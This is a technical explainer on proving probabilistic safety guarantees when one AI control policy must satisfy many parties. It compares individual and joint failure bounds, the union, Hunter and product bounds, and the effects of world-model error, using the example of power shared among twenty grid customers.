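# Joint and individual probabilistic safety guarantees when one AI policy must satisfy many parties

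## Two promises: each party is protected, or no party is harmed

A probabilistic safety guarantee is a proved upper limit on the chance that a system does something its designers have ruled out. Regulators hold aircraft and nuclear plants to strict quantitative safety standards of this kind, and some AI researchers want developers of advanced AI systems to meet similar ones. Meeting them is harder when a single policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions, affects many people and organisations, because each party may have its own safety constraint. For instance, when a controller shares out electricity, a hospital needs an uninterrupted supply, while a cold store can do without power for an hour but not for six.

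A guarantee for such a policy can limit the chance that each party's constraint fails, considered separately, or the chance that at least one party's constraint fails. The two are easy to confuse in ordinary speech, but with 20 parties, the second probability can be 20 times the first.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a general framework for such guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They start from the premise that testing alone cannot provide these guarantees, because testers may search for months and still miss a serious failure that users find in a day. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that three components produce together.

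The first component is a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its environment. Given a state and an action, it returns a probability distribution over what happens next. When no single distribution is defensible, as with much human behaviour, it may return a set of them. The second is a safety specification, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. Formally, it is a function that assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of harm. The third is a verifier, an algorithm that computes or bounds this number. The system qualifies if the verifier's result falls within a permissible range.

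Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers by what they can establish, from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10. A level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read and check. Even at these levels, the bound holds only relative to the world model, so an error in the model can invalidate it.

Verification cannot settle whether a probability of 1% is low enough. Dalrymple and colleagues leave that to society, ideally through collective deliberation that determines the risk criteria encoded in the specification. They expect a written specification to help, since outsiders can read and dispute it, and parties who distrust one another can all check the same certificate. How the deliberation should work is much less clear. The British research agency ARIA runs a £59 million programme built on this framework,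 and its 2024 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, sought bargaining methods for stakeholders whose risk tolerances conflict irreconcilably. The May 2026 revision of the programme's thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, still lists the problem as an open challenge.

Besides the percentage, such a deliberation has to settle whether the 1% applies to each party or to all the parties together. The definition leaves this open because it allows a single specification or a set of them.

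These guarantees remain an aspiration for the most capable general-purpose models. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), existing methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. The guarantees are closer to achievable for controllers of well-understood physical systems, where the mathematics of protecting many parties is the same.

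### The two guarantees defined

Here m parties share one policy, and the policy, the world model and the period from time 0 to time T are fixed. Each run of the policy over that period produces a trajectory, the sequence of states the modelled world passes through. Because the model includes chance, trajectories differ between runs, and the probability P is taken over these runs. A 1% probability of violation therefore means that 1% of runs under the world model contain a violation, not that 1% of the parties are harmed or that the proof has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the world model supplies a set of distributions, the bound must hold under every one of them.

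Let V_i be the event that party i's constraint breaks at any time from 0 to T. The individual guarantee sets a separate limit for each party:

P(V_i) ≤ ε_i for every i = 1, 2, …, m

In words, party 1 suffers a violation in at most a share ε_1 of runs, party 2 in at most a share ε_2, and so on down the list. The joint guarantee sets one limit on the event that at least one party's constraint breaks:

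P(V_1 ∪ V_2 ∪ … ∪ V_m) ≤ ε

The joint guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − ε, every party's constraint holds for the whole period. Optimisation theorists have long worked with both kinds of guarantee. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, call them individual and joint chance constraints. A chance constraint requires a condition to hold with at least a given probability.

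A violation counts once, no matter when it happens or how often it recurs. If the hospital's supply dips at three in the morning and again at seven in the evening, V_i occurs at the first dip and the second changes nothing. A theorem in *Hybrid Safety Verification of Multi-Agent Systems using ψ-Weighted CBFs and PAC Guarantees* (2025) likewise bounds the probability that any safety constraint between any two agents fails at some point during [0, T]. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), an earlier version of the ARIA programme's thesis, uses a slightly different form, in which, if condition A holds at a time t0, the probability that condition B holds at a later time t1 lies within a stated range. The two forms agree if the model's state includes a flag that is set at the first violation and stays set, because B can then refer to the flag.

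The length of the period matters as much as the percentage. A limit of 1% for each half-hour is a much weaker promise than a limit of 1% for the day, because a day has 48 half-hours and the chance of a violation in at least one of them could reach 48%. A limit of 1% for the day still allows a party an average of 3.65 bad days a year. Dalrymple and colleagues see a practical advantage in short periods, since a verifier has less to cover. If the system does not pass verification again when the period ends, operations stop or move to a safe mode.

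### Twenty parties on one grid

Electricity supply is a realistic example. Dalrymple lists real-time power dispatch as a candidate application for guaranteed AI control. *ARIA SAGEflex* is a project on AI agents that would coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid. According to the project's description, the lack of safety guarantees keeps system operators from adopting multi-agent reinforcement learning (many AI agents learning by trial and error) for this job.

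Suppose an AI controller divides a limited supply among 20 parties for one day, including a hospital, a pumping station, a cold store, a bus depot and apartment blocks. Each party has its own minimum supply, and under the world model each has exactly a 1% chance of falling below that minimum. These 20 probabilities do not determine the chance that at least one party is harmed during the day, because that also depends on how the failures overlap.

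The parties' harms may always coincide. For example, the only danger might be a cold evening that the demand forecast misses, when the whole network fails. The chance that someone is harmed is then 1%, the same as each party's own chance of harm.

Failures may be independent, for example when each party depends on its own switchgear and a fault in one does not affect the others. The probability that all 20 parties are protected for the day is then 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%, so the chance that at least one is not is 18.2%.

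Alternatively, the losses may never coincide. Suppose shortages occur on 20% of days, and the controller responds to each by cutting off one of the 20 parties at random. Each party loses its supply with probability 20% × 1/20 = 1%, as before, but some party loses it on 20% of days.

Over 1,000 days, the three cases look like this on average:

| How the failures overlap | Days with at least one failure | Party failures in total | Parties harmed on a typical bad day |
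|---|---|---|---|
| Always coincide | 10 | 200 | 20 |
| Independent | 182 | 200 | 1.1 |
| Never coincide | 200 | 200 | 1 |

Every row has the same total of 200 failures, because 20 parties with a 1% chance each average 200 failures in 1,000 days however the failures overlap. A party that knows only its own 1% chance cannot tell which row applies. The first and last rows show the extremes, since with these individual probabilities the chance that at least one party is harmed cannot be below 1% or above 20%.

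### What each guarantee implies

However much the parties' violations overlap, a joint bound of ε gives every party an individual bound of ε, because any run in which party i suffers a violation is a run in which someone does. Conversely, for m parties, individual bounds of ε/m give a joint bound of ε by the union bound, the rule that the probability of any of several events is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. A lemma in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) extends this to unequal individual limits that add up to no more than ε. Equal shares are the usual choice in practice, according to *Event Constrained Programming* (2025), and they tend to be conservative, with the true joint probability of a violation well under the limit.

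Individual bounds of ε, on the other hand, do not give a joint bound of ε. All they secure is a joint bound of mε. With 20 parties and ε at 1%, the relations form a chain:

each party at most 0.05% ⇒ any party at most 1% ⇒ each party at most 1% ⇒ any party at most 20%

None of the implications holds in reverse, so whether an individual or a joint guarantee is stronger depends on the numbers. An individual limit of 0.05%, or one bad day in about five and a half years, is more demanding than a joint limit of 1%, which is more demanding than an individual limit of 1%. If a developer truthfully reports that no party faces a risk above 1%, a regulator can conclude only that the chance of someone being harmed is at most 20%.

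But twenty is a maximum, and a real system may stay far below it, either because of overlap or because many parties face much less risk than their limit allows. *Chance Constraints for Improving the Security of AC Optimal Power Flow* (2018) defends separate limits for power networks partly on the ground that only a few constraints are active at a time, so limiting each one keeps the joint probability of a violation low enough.

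The chance that at least one party is harmed can be lower than the sum of the individual limits because failures overlap or because many parties face much less risk than their limit allows. *Chance Constraints for Improving the Security of AC Optimal Power Flow* (2018) defends separate limits for power networks partly because few constraints are active at any one time, so limiting each one also holds down the joint probability. If 18 of the 20 parties had supply to spare and only two had a failure risk near 1%, the chance of any failure could hardly exceed 2%. But this would depend on the particular network, and the individual limits alone would not prove it.

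### Whom each guarantee serves

An individual guarantee gives each party a claim of its own. The hospital can compare its ε_i with the risk it is willing to bear, buy a generator if the figure is too high, and hold the operator to the figure, without knowing anything about the other 19 parties. Each party can also have a different limit, perhaps 0.01% for the hospital and 2% for the cold store. *Multiple Joint Chance Constraints Approximation for Uncertainty Modeling in Dispatch Problems* (2024) keeps several risk levels separate because stakeholders in a power system differ in their aversion to risk. Separate limits also help the operator by showing which components or areas have high risk.

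A joint guarantee suits an operator or regulator who must answer for any failure, whoever it harms. In *DC Optimal Power Flow with Joint Chance Constraints*, Peña-Ordieres, Molzahn and colleagues (2019) define acceptable risk for an electricity network as the probability that at least one engineering limit is violated. They grant that separate risk limits make it easier to allocate risk to individual components, but argue that a joint limit protects the whole system much better. Similarly, in *Unifying Chance-Constrained and Robust Optimal Power Flow for Resilient Network Operations* (2023), the system operator chooses ε, which also serves as a measure of overall security.

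The comparison with power engineering is limited because the constraints in those studies belong mostly to lines and generators. Unlike this equipment, a household or hospital has a grievance if it carries more than its share of the risk.

A joint bound also does not account for how many parties fail together. Under this bound, the total blackout in the first row of the table is the best of the three cases because it happens on only 10 days in 1,000. ARIA's call for proposals mentions the societal risk curve, which would show the difference. This curve, used in nuclear energy and aviation, plots how often hazardous events occur against the number of deaths they cause, but it does not show who dies.

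A joint guarantee also allows all the risk to fall on one party. Under a joint limit of 1%, the controller may give the pumping station the entire 1% and the other 19 parties none. If cutting off the station is the cheapest response to a shortage, minimising cost favours doing so every time, and the joint guarantee still holds. The station is protected only by the individual bound of 1% that the joint bound implies, which is 20 times an equal share. To prevent this, the operator has to add individual limits, such as a 0.2% limit for each party alongside the 1% joint limit. The people deciding on acceptable risk then have up to 21 numbers to agree on, one for each party plus the joint limit.

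## What separate bounds imply about the chance of any failure

The range of 1% to 20% for the 20 parties on the grid is one case of a general rule. Write p_i for the true value of P(V_i) under the world model. Then

max(p_1, …, p_m) ≤ P(V_1 ∪ … ∪ V_m) ≤ min(1, p_1 + … + p_m)

The chance of any failure is at least the largest individual failure probability and at most the sum of the individual probabilities, capped at 100%. The upper limit is the union bound. George Boole's work of 1854 already implied these limits, and Maurice Fréchet derived them explicitly in 1935.

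### Why the limits hold

The lower limit holds because harm to any one party counts as a failure, so the chance of any failure is at least the largest p_i.

For the upper limit, let N be the number of parties harmed in a run. Party i adds p_i to the average of N, so that average is p_1 + … + p_m. Let A equal 1 if anyone is harmed and 0 otherwise. The average of A is the chance of any failure, and A never exceeds N, so the chance of any failure is at most p_1 + … + p_m.

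By the same argument, the union bound overstates the chance of any failure by exactly the average number of parties harmed beyond the first. In the total blackout case of the 20-party example, 19 extra parties lose their supply on 1% of days. That averages 0.19 parties per day, which is the difference between the 20% bound and the true 1% chance.

Neither limit can be improved without more information, because there are systems that reach each of them. Suppose a random number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 at the start of each run, decides who fails. If party i fails whenever U is below p_i, then whenever anyone fails, the party with the largest p_i fails too, so the chance of any failure is the largest p_i. The upper limit is reached if each party instead has a segment of length p_i, with the segments laid end to end from 0, and fails when U lands in its segment. If the total length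 is at most 1, the segments do not overlap, and the chance of any failure is that total. If it is more than 1, the excess wraps round to 0, the segments cover the whole interval, and someone fails in every run. Values between the limits can be reached by tossing a biased coin before each run to choose between the two arrangements.

Yang, Alajaji and Takahara (2017), in *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information*, prove that a bound is the best possible for the information it uses if and only if some collection of events reaches it, so this kind of construction works in general. They also show that when only the sum of the individual probabilities is known, the upper limit stays the same, but the best lower limit drops from the largest probability to the average one.

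Individual guarantees give only the limits ε_i, not the true probabilities p_i. If we replace each p_i with ε_i, the upper bound on the chance of any failure still holds, but the lower bound may not, because every p_i could be far below its limit, or zero.

### How the bound degrades as parties multiply

In the table below, each party has a failure probability of exactly 1%, and the number of parties grows. The last column instead shows the equal share ε/m that each party's failure probability must not exceed for the union bound to prove a joint limit of 1%.

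| Parties | Failures always coincide | Failures independent | Failures overlap as little as possible (the union bound) | Share per party for a joint limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1% | 18.2% | 20% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% | 100% (vacuous) | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 99.996% | 100% (vacuous) | 0.001% |

At 100 parties the union bound reaches 100% and becomes vacuous, meaning it no longer rules anything out. This happens whenever m is at least 1/ε, so individual limits of 0.1% would keep the bound informative for up to 999 parties. The failures in the fourth column can be mutually exclusive for up to 100 parties, but not for 1,000, because a run then averages 10 party failures. The wrapped segments spread these failures evenly, so exactly 10 parties fail in every run.

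The 1,000 individual limits in the last row are consistent with a failure every day, but also with failures on only one day in 100, if all the parties always fail together. A vacuous bound therefore does not mean that the system is dangerous.

The shares in the last column shrink quickly as the number of parties grows. With 100 parties, the system may fail each party on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. With 1,000 parties, the limit is about once in 274 years. If the failures are mutually exclusive, looser limits would not guarantee the joint limit. If the failures always coincide, a limit of 1% for each party would have been enough, so with 1,000 parties the developer has made the system 1,000 times safer for each party than the joint limit required.

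### When the sum is nearly exact

The union bound loses little when two parties are seldom harmed in the same run. For independent failures the loss is easy to bound. The number of parties harmed beyond the first is never more than the number of pairs harmed together, and parties i and j are harmed together with probability p_i × p_j. Adding this up over all pairs gives at most half the square of the total risk. If S stands for p_1 + … + p_m, then

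S − S²/2 ≤ P(any failure) ≤ S

The gap is therefore second order in the total risk. When the individual limits add up to 1%, the true chance of any failure is at least 0.995%, however many parties there are.

Ono, Williams and Blackmore use this argument in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* to defend the union bound as a planning tool. Their planner splits a risk budget, the total probability of violation the user allows, into shares for the separate constraints. They measure conservatism as the budget minus the true probability of failure. Conservatism is zero when violations are mutually exclusive. When all N constraints always fail together, it is (N−1)/N of the budget, so a planner that divides 1% equally among 20 constraints has a true risk of only 0.05%. For independent violations, they put the true risk at roughly 0.99% for a budget of 1%.

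They expect most practical problems to be closer to the case where failures are mutually exclusive than to the case where they coincide. That is reasonable for their main application, vehicles that must avoid obstacles, because a vehicle that hits one obstacle usually doesn't hit another. It is less reasonable for parties who depend on the same supply, because one bad forecast can harm them all.

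The approximation is also accurate only when the total is small. With 20 independent parties at 1% each, the sum is 1.8 percentage points too high. With 100 such parties it is 100%, which is 1.58 times the true 63.4%. That is close to the largest ratio possible under independence. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) describes the known result that, for independent events, the union bound capped at 100% is at most e/(e−1), or about 1.582, times the true probability. The ratio approaches this limit for n events with probability 1/n each as n grows, and the 100-party row of the table is the case n = 100.

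Overlap between failures can lower the chance of any failure much further below the union bound. That chance is at least the largest individual failure probability, which is at least the average of the m individual probabilities. The union bound is the sum of those probabilities, so it is at most m times the true chance. It is exactly m times the true chance when all parties have the same failure probability and always fail together.

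A developer who finds that failures are independent for every pair of parties also can't conclude that all the failures are independent together. Suppose you toss two fair coins and consider three events: the first coin lands heads, the second lands heads, and the two coins match. Any two of these events are independent, but if two of them happen, the third must happen too.

Ramachandra and Natarajan derive the best upper limit on the chance of any failure when every pair of failures is independent and nothing more is known. It is the sum of the probabilities, minus the largest of them multiplied by the sum of the others. For the 20 parties this is 20% − 1% × 19%, or 19.81%. Checking all 190 pairs therefore lowers the provable limit by only 0.19 percentage points from the union bound of 20%, while full independence would lower it to 18.2%. They also prove that the union bound is at most 4/3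 of the pairwise limit, a ratio that occurs when one failure has probability one half and the probabilities of the others add up to one half.

### The product bound

If the failures are independent, the chance of any failure is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_m). In *Rectangular Confidence Regions for the Means of Multivariate Normal Distributions*, Šidák (1967) proved that, for an important family of multivariate normal models, this expression is an upper bound even when the failures are dependent. He was working on the analogous statistical problem of making several confidence intervals correct at the same time.

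Suppose that party i is safe as long as some deviation X_i, such as the difference between its voltage and the nominal value, stays between −c_i and +c_i. If the deviations have a joint normal distribution and average zero, then

P(V_1 ∪ … ∪ V_m) ≤ 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_m)

whatever the correlations between them. For the 20 parties this brings the limit down from 20% to 18.2%.

Each condition matters. The mutually exclusive failures in the table have a 20% chance of any failure, which exceeds the product bound of 18.2%, so the bound does not hold for every distribution. It can also fail for normal deviations when the band is not symmetric. Suppose two parties draw on one fixed supply, and X is the amount that the controller diverts from party 1 to party 2. Party 1 runs short when X is above c, and party 2 runs short when X is below −c. If X is normal with average zero, each party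 has the same failure probability p and they never fail together. The chance of any failure is then 2p, which exceeds the product bound of 2p − p². Parties that compete for a scarce resource often have one-sided limits and negatively correlated shortfalls. With one-sided limits, the product bound is guaranteed to hold for normal deviations only if no two of them are negatively correlated.

When a guarantee covers a whole period, V_i can occur at any moment. Šidák's inequality separates one coordinate at a time, so it would multiply together a probability for each party at each moment. The Gaussian correlation inequality is more general and gives one factor per party for the whole period. Under this inequality, the normal probability that a point lies in two convex sets, both symmetric about the origin, is at least the product of the two separate probabilities. If party i must stay inside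 a symmetric band at every moment, its safe trajectories form such a set. Thomas Royen published a proof of this decades-old conjecture in 2014, and *Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality* (Latała and Matlak, 2015) presents it.

The product bound helps little when failures are rare, because it can only remove a gap that is second order in the total risk. If a joint limit of 1% is split equally among 20 parties, the product bound raises each party's share from 0.05% to 0.0502%. Evidence that failures overlap would help much more, but neither the product bound nor the assumption of independence uses it.

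### Subtracting the overlaps along a tree

Suppose the verifier also knows how often each pair of parties fails together. Subtracting all of these overlaps from the sum of individual failure probabilities would subtract some runs too many times. A run in which all 20 parties fail is counted 20 times in the sum but 190 times in the overlaps. In 1976 Hunter found a way to subtract overlaps that keeps the bound valid, and Worsley derived the same bound in 1982.

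Draw the parties as points and join some of them with lines, so that every point is connected to every other and the lines form no loop. This is a spanning tree, and for 20 points it has 19 lines. Hunter's bound subtracts only the overlaps that lie on the tree:

P(V_1 ∪ … ∪ V_m) ≤ (p_1 + … + p_m) − (sum of P(V_i ∩ V_j) over the lines of the tree)

To see why it holds, suppose k ≥ 1 parties fail in a run. Since the tree has no loops, at most k − 1 of its lines join two failed parties. The run therefore counts k times in the first sum and at most k − 1 times in the second, a difference of at least 1. A run without a failure counts zero times in both.

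If each pair of the 20 parties fails together with probability 0.5%, then when one party loses its supply, any other has a 50% chance of losing it too. The bound is then 20% − 19 × 0.5% = 10.5%, about half the union bound.

This upper limit is the best possible with these numbers. If there is a total blackout on 0.5% of days, and exactly one randomly chosen party fails on a further 10% of days, then each party fails on 1% of days, each pair fails together on 0.5%, and someone is harmed on 10.5%. The true chance may still be much lower. The best lower limit from the individual and pairwise sums, which Yang and colleagues credit to Dawson and Sankoff, is 1.9% here. The chance is this low if ten or eleven randomly chosen parties fail together on every day that has a failure. Knowing how often pairs fail together therefore narrows the range from 1%–20% to 1.9%–10.5%.

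If all the overlaps are equal, every tree gives the same answer. Otherwise the choice matters, and 20 points have 20¹⁸ spanning trees, too many to try in turn. Kruskal's algorithm quickly finds the best one, which has the largest total overlap. It goes through the pairs from the largest overlap to the smallest and keeps each pair unless it would close a loop. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) correctly states that the algorithm returns the best tree, while Yang and colleagues wrongly describe the tree as suboptimal.

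The robot navigation paper compares Hunter's bound with two simpler ones. Kwerel's bound uses only the total of the individual probabilities and the total of the pairwise overlaps. Kounias's bound uses the overlaps between one chosen party and each of the others, which amounts to a star-shaped tree. Hunter's bound is never worse than either, and the following example shows how much better it can be. Suppose ten of the parties are on one substation and ten on another. Each substation fails on 0.9% of days, and the two never fail on the same day. Each party also fails alone on a further 0.1% of days.

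| Bound | Pairwise information it uses | Limit on the chance of any failure |
|---|---|---|
| Union | None | 20% |
| Kwerel | Total of all overlaps | 11.9% |
| Kounias | Overlaps with one chosen party | 11.9% |
| Hunter | Overlaps along the best tree | 3.8% |

The true chance is also 3.8%, with 1.8% from the substations and 2% from the individual faults. Hunter's bound is exact here because its tree can run through both groups of ten, while a star is centred in only one of them.

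A verifier does not have to compute all 190 overlaps. For the robot, the navigation paper also tries a fixed tree that joins each event only to the next one in sequence. This chain takes less computation but may give a looser limit. For 20 parties in a row along a power line, it would need only 19 pairwise probabilities.

Individual guarantees put upper limits on each party's chance of harm, but Hunter's bound subtracts overlaps, so a verifier must also prove a lower limit on the chance that both parties in each overlap are harmed. Safety analysis does not normally set out to establish this. Underestimating an overlap only makes the bound more conservative. Ramachandra and Natarajan cite a 2014 result that Hunter's bound is the best possible when the only pairwise information is a set of lower limits like these.

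### The best bound from partial information

When the pairwise probabilities are known exactly, Hunter's bound is not always the tightest possible. Ramachandra and Natarajan give an example with four events, whose probabilities of 35%, 19%, 13% and 20% add up to 87%. The largest pairwise overlaps are 3% between events 1 and 4, 2.2% between 1 and 3, 1.9% between 3 and 4, and 1.8% between 2 and 4. Kruskal's algorithm keeps the first two, skips the third because it would close a loop, and keeps the fourth. Hunter's bound is therefore 87% − 7% = 80%. The tightest upper bound that the individual and pairwise probabilities allow is 78.4%.

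To find that lowest limit, one can search over all the ways in which the failures could be distributed. Hailperin set this up as a linear program in 1965. A scenario is a list of who fails and who does not, such as "parties 3 and 7 fail, and everyone else is safe". With m parties there are 2^m scenarios, and the program has one unknown for each, its probability. It looks for the probabilities that make the total for all scenarios with at least one failure as large as possible, subject to four conditions:

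- every probability is zero or more;
- all the probabilities add up to 1;
- the scenarios in which party i fails add up to p_i;
- the scenarios in which parties i and j both fail add up to the known overlap.

Maximizing the chance of any failure gives the best upper limit, and minimizing it gives the best lower limit. Anything else known, such as the probability that three particular parties fail together, can be added to the program as another equation. If the program has only the individual probabilities, it returns the Fréchet limits.

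The method becomes impractical for many parties because the number of unknowns doubles with each party added. Four parties give 16 unknowns. Twenty give 1,048,576, linked by 211 equations, which is large but within reach of modern solvers. A hundred give about 1.3 × 10³⁰, too many to write down. The method therefore suits a monitor that watches a handful of constraints on a software agent much better than a guarantee for a city.

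The simpler bounds can be derived from the linear program's dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Its unknowns are a constant and a weight for each party and each pair. The total for a scenario is the constant plus the weights of the parties that fail and of the pairs that fail together. If this total is never negative, and is at least 1 whenever someone fails, then the constant plus the weighted sum of the known probabilities is an upper limit on the chance of any failure. The union bound gives each party a weight of 1 and each pair a weight of 0. Hunter's bound changes the weight to −1 for pairs on the tree. For 20 parties, the dual has only 211 unknowns but over a million conditions, one for each scenario. Bounds such as Hunter's don't require checking these conditions one by one, because a short argument covers all the scenarios at once.

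Another way to shrink the program is to track only how many parties fail, not which ones. Twenty parties then need 21 unknowns. When the parties are interchangeable, as in the example with 0.5% overlaps, this does not loosen the limit. In the example with two substations, it discards the information about which parties fail together, and the limit rises from 3.8% to Kwerel's 11.9%.

Individual and pairwise failure probabilities must also be consistent with each other. Twenty parties cannot each have a 10% chance of failure if no two ever fail together, because the chance that at least one fails would be 200%. Estimates from different models or records can contain less obvious contradictions. Ramachandra and Natarajan note that deciding whether a given set of individual and pairwise probabilities is possible is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

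Better bounds also take more computation when the policy is not yet fixed, because an optimiser changes the overlaps each time it changes the policy, whereas a verifier checking a finished policy can treat them as given. Singh and Watson (2019), in *Approximating Two-Stage Chance-Constrained Programs with Classical Probability Bounds*, tested this on a planning problem with 24 hourly constraints and a joint limit on the chance of breaking any of them. The planner commits to a quantity for each hour before knowing the supply, and tries to maximise revenue minus the cost of covering shortfalls. They represented the uncertain supply with 250 or 500 random scenarios. Tracking the overlaps takes a variable for every pair of hours in every scenario, which comes to 69,000 variables with 250 scenarios.

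In the first batch of tests, using the union bound lost between 2.7% and 3.7% of the best achievable value under a joint limit of 1%, and between 7.3% and 8.5% under a limit of 3%. Each problem took one to three seconds to solve. The best upper bound based on the two sums, equivalent to Kwerel's, recovered the whole loss in one of eight tests, after nearly half an hour. In the other seven it reached the 35-minute time limit with a result as far from the optimum as the union bound's, or further. The union bound's losses were modest even though the supplies in half the tests were almost perfectly correlated from hour to hour, a case in which it can badly overstate the probability of failure. A bound that overstates this probability many times over may therefore worsen the objective by only a few per cent, at least where adding a little margin has little effect on the objective.

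## Failures that share a cause in the world model

Because safety certificates hold only relative to a world model, one error in the model can invalidate many of them. Suppose each of the 20 parties on the grid hires its own verifier, and each verifier proves a 1% limit on its client's risk. Even if the proofs use different methods and contain no mistakes, they all rely on one demand forecast. If that forecast leaves out the cold evening on which the whole network fails, all 20 certificates are wrong. Agreement among the verifiers makes a mathematical error very unlikely, but it is not evidence that the forecast is right.

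Engineers often combine safeguards by multiplying their failure probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two redundant components that each fail at most once in n uses. If the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² uses. By that rule, two certificates that each bound the probability of failure at 1% would give a combined bound of 0.01%. But if both depend on the same world model, and that model has a 2% chance of being badly wrong, together they cannot support a bound below 2%.

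### One bad world in a hundred

Suppose a policy must satisfy 20 parties, and its developer is unsure which of many candidate worlds is the real one. In 1% of these worlds, weighted by plausibility, the policy breaks every party's constraint, and in the other 99% it breaks none. Each party then faces a 1% risk. The chance that at least one constraint is broken is also 1%, because the bad worlds are the same for everyone.

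The average number of parties harmed is 0.2, the same as with independent failures. But if failures were independent, the chance that at least one party is harmed would rise to 18.2%, and the chance that all 20 are harmed together would fall to 1 in 10⁴⁰.

The 1% also means something different when it describes uncertainty about the world. If the network fails on 1% of days, about ten of every 1,000 days are bad. If there is instead a 1% chance that the real world is a bad one, either all 1,000 days are bad or none are. In this simple example, a single safe day rules out the bad worlds. A more realistic bad world would break constraints only in rare conditions, so a safe summer would be little evidence that the constraints will hold on a cold January evening.

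A shared cause can link failures even if they are independent within each world. Suppose the world model has a 98% chance of being right. If it is right, each party fails independently with probability 0.05%, and if it is wrong, each fails independently with probability 50%. Each party's overall chance of failing is then 1.05%. Once one party has failed, the probability that the model is wrong rises from 2% to 95%, and every other party's risk rises to about 48%.

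### The number of parties harmed

The distribution of N, the number of parties harmed in a run, gives the probability of each value from 0 to m. It is often easiest to read as the chance that at least k parties suffer harm, for each k. For the two cases above, it looks like this:

| Parties harmed | Independent failures | One bad world in a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 18.2% | 1% |
| At least 2 | 1.7% | 1% |
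| At least 3 | 0.1% | 1% |
| At least 5 | 0.00014% | 1% |
| All 20 | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1% |

Each column, continued through all 20 rows, adds up to 0.2, the average of N, because a run that harms k parties counts once in each of the first k rows. If the individual risks stay the same, any reduction in the first row must therefore increase the total of the rows below it by the same amount.

A joint guarantee limits the chance that at least one party is harmed. Larger failures can't be more likely than that, so a joint limit of 1% also caps the chance of a total blackout at 1%, but it sets no stricter limit for large failures. Individual guarantees limit the average of N, the number of parties harmed, which gives a weak cap on large failures. With 20 parties and a risk of at most 1% each, the average is at most 0.2, so the chance that ten or more parties are harmed is at most 0.2/10, or 2%.

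A regulator who cares about mass failure can set a limit for it alongside the 1% joint limit, for example a 0.01% chance that five or more parties suffer harm. A verifier can bound this probability if the model's state includes a count of the parties harmed so far.

### Counting model error once

Let P be the probability under the world model and P_real the true probability. The model error η is the most by which the two can differ on any event:

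|P_real(A) − P(A)| ≤ η for every event A

The smallest such η is the total variation distance between the two distributions. *Topologies of Stochastic Markov Models* (2014) uses this distance to transfer the probability of meeting a specification from one system to another. This is useful because parameters are estimated from data, which makes every model somewhat inaccurate.

"At least one party's constraint breaks" is a single event, so the model misstates its probability by at most η. With the union bound, this gives

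P_real(V_1 ∪ … ∪ V_m) ≤ P(V_1 ∪ … ∪ V_m) + η ≤ ε_1 + … + ε_m + η

The error enters once, however many parties there are. A less careful calculation first corrects each party's limit to ε_i + η and then adds up the corrected limits, which counts the error m times:

P_real(V_1 ∪ … ∪ V_m) ≤ ε_1 + … + ε_m + mη

Both inequalities are true, but their bounds can differ widely. With 20 parties, individual limits of 0.05% and a model error of 2%, the first gives a bound of 20 × 0.05% + 2% = 3%, and the second gives 20 × 2.05% = 41%.

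The 3% figure can occur. Suppose that under the model no two parties ever fail together, and the chance that at least one party fails is 1%. In reality, 2% of runs, all of which the model counts as safe, end in a total blackout. Each party's risk is then 2.05%, and the chance that at least one party fails is 3%. Each party's risk has risen by the full 2 percentage points, but the same runs cause every increase.

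This error weakens the individual guarantees much more than the joint one. Each party's limit rises from 0.05% to 2.05%, a factor of 41, while the joint limit only triples. Tightening the individual limits also achieves little while the model error is large. If the developer cuts a party's limit from 1% to 0.05%, however much performance that sacrifices, the party's actual limit falls only from 3% to 2.05%.

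The model error can be counted once only if all the parties share one model. If 20 developers certify 20 parties with 20 separate models, each with an error of 2%, the errors may occur on different days, and the best available joint bound is 41%. Sharing one model keeps the joint bound small, but it also exposes every party to a mass failure.

Adding errors per party can still give a lower limit when the model is accurate for each party but poor overall. Let η_i be the model's largest error in P(V_i) alone. If each η_i is 0.05%, the second method gives 20 × 0.1% = 2%, less than the 3% from an overall error of 2%. A developer can calculate both limits and use the smaller.

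### Model error grows with the period

A developer is more likely to know how accurate a model is over the next half-hour than over a year. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove how the one-step error accumulates. If matching states of the model and the real system differ by at most e in what happens at the next step, then the error for any event over k steps satisfies

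η ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^k ≤ ke

Suppose the model and the real system run side by side, linked so that they make the same move as often as possible. At each step they stay together with probability at least 1 − e, so they stay together for all k steps with probability at least (1 − e)^k. An event can happen in one and not the other only in runs where they separate. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same expression for a model that is wrong with probability at most e at each step.

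With half-hour steps, an error of 0.042% per step allows η to reach 2% over a day, 13% over a week, 45% over 30 days and more than 99.9% over a year. A daily joint limit of 3% can therefore be useful even when a yearly limit from the same model would be vacuous.

This bound is the best possible in general, but some systems accumulate error far more slowly. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Distances between Markov Chains*, compare two processes that work like a fair coin and a slightly biased one. If the biased coin lands heads 50.1% of the time, the bound on η is 95% after 3,000 tosses, while η is about 4%. It takes nearly 4 million tosses for η to reach 95%.

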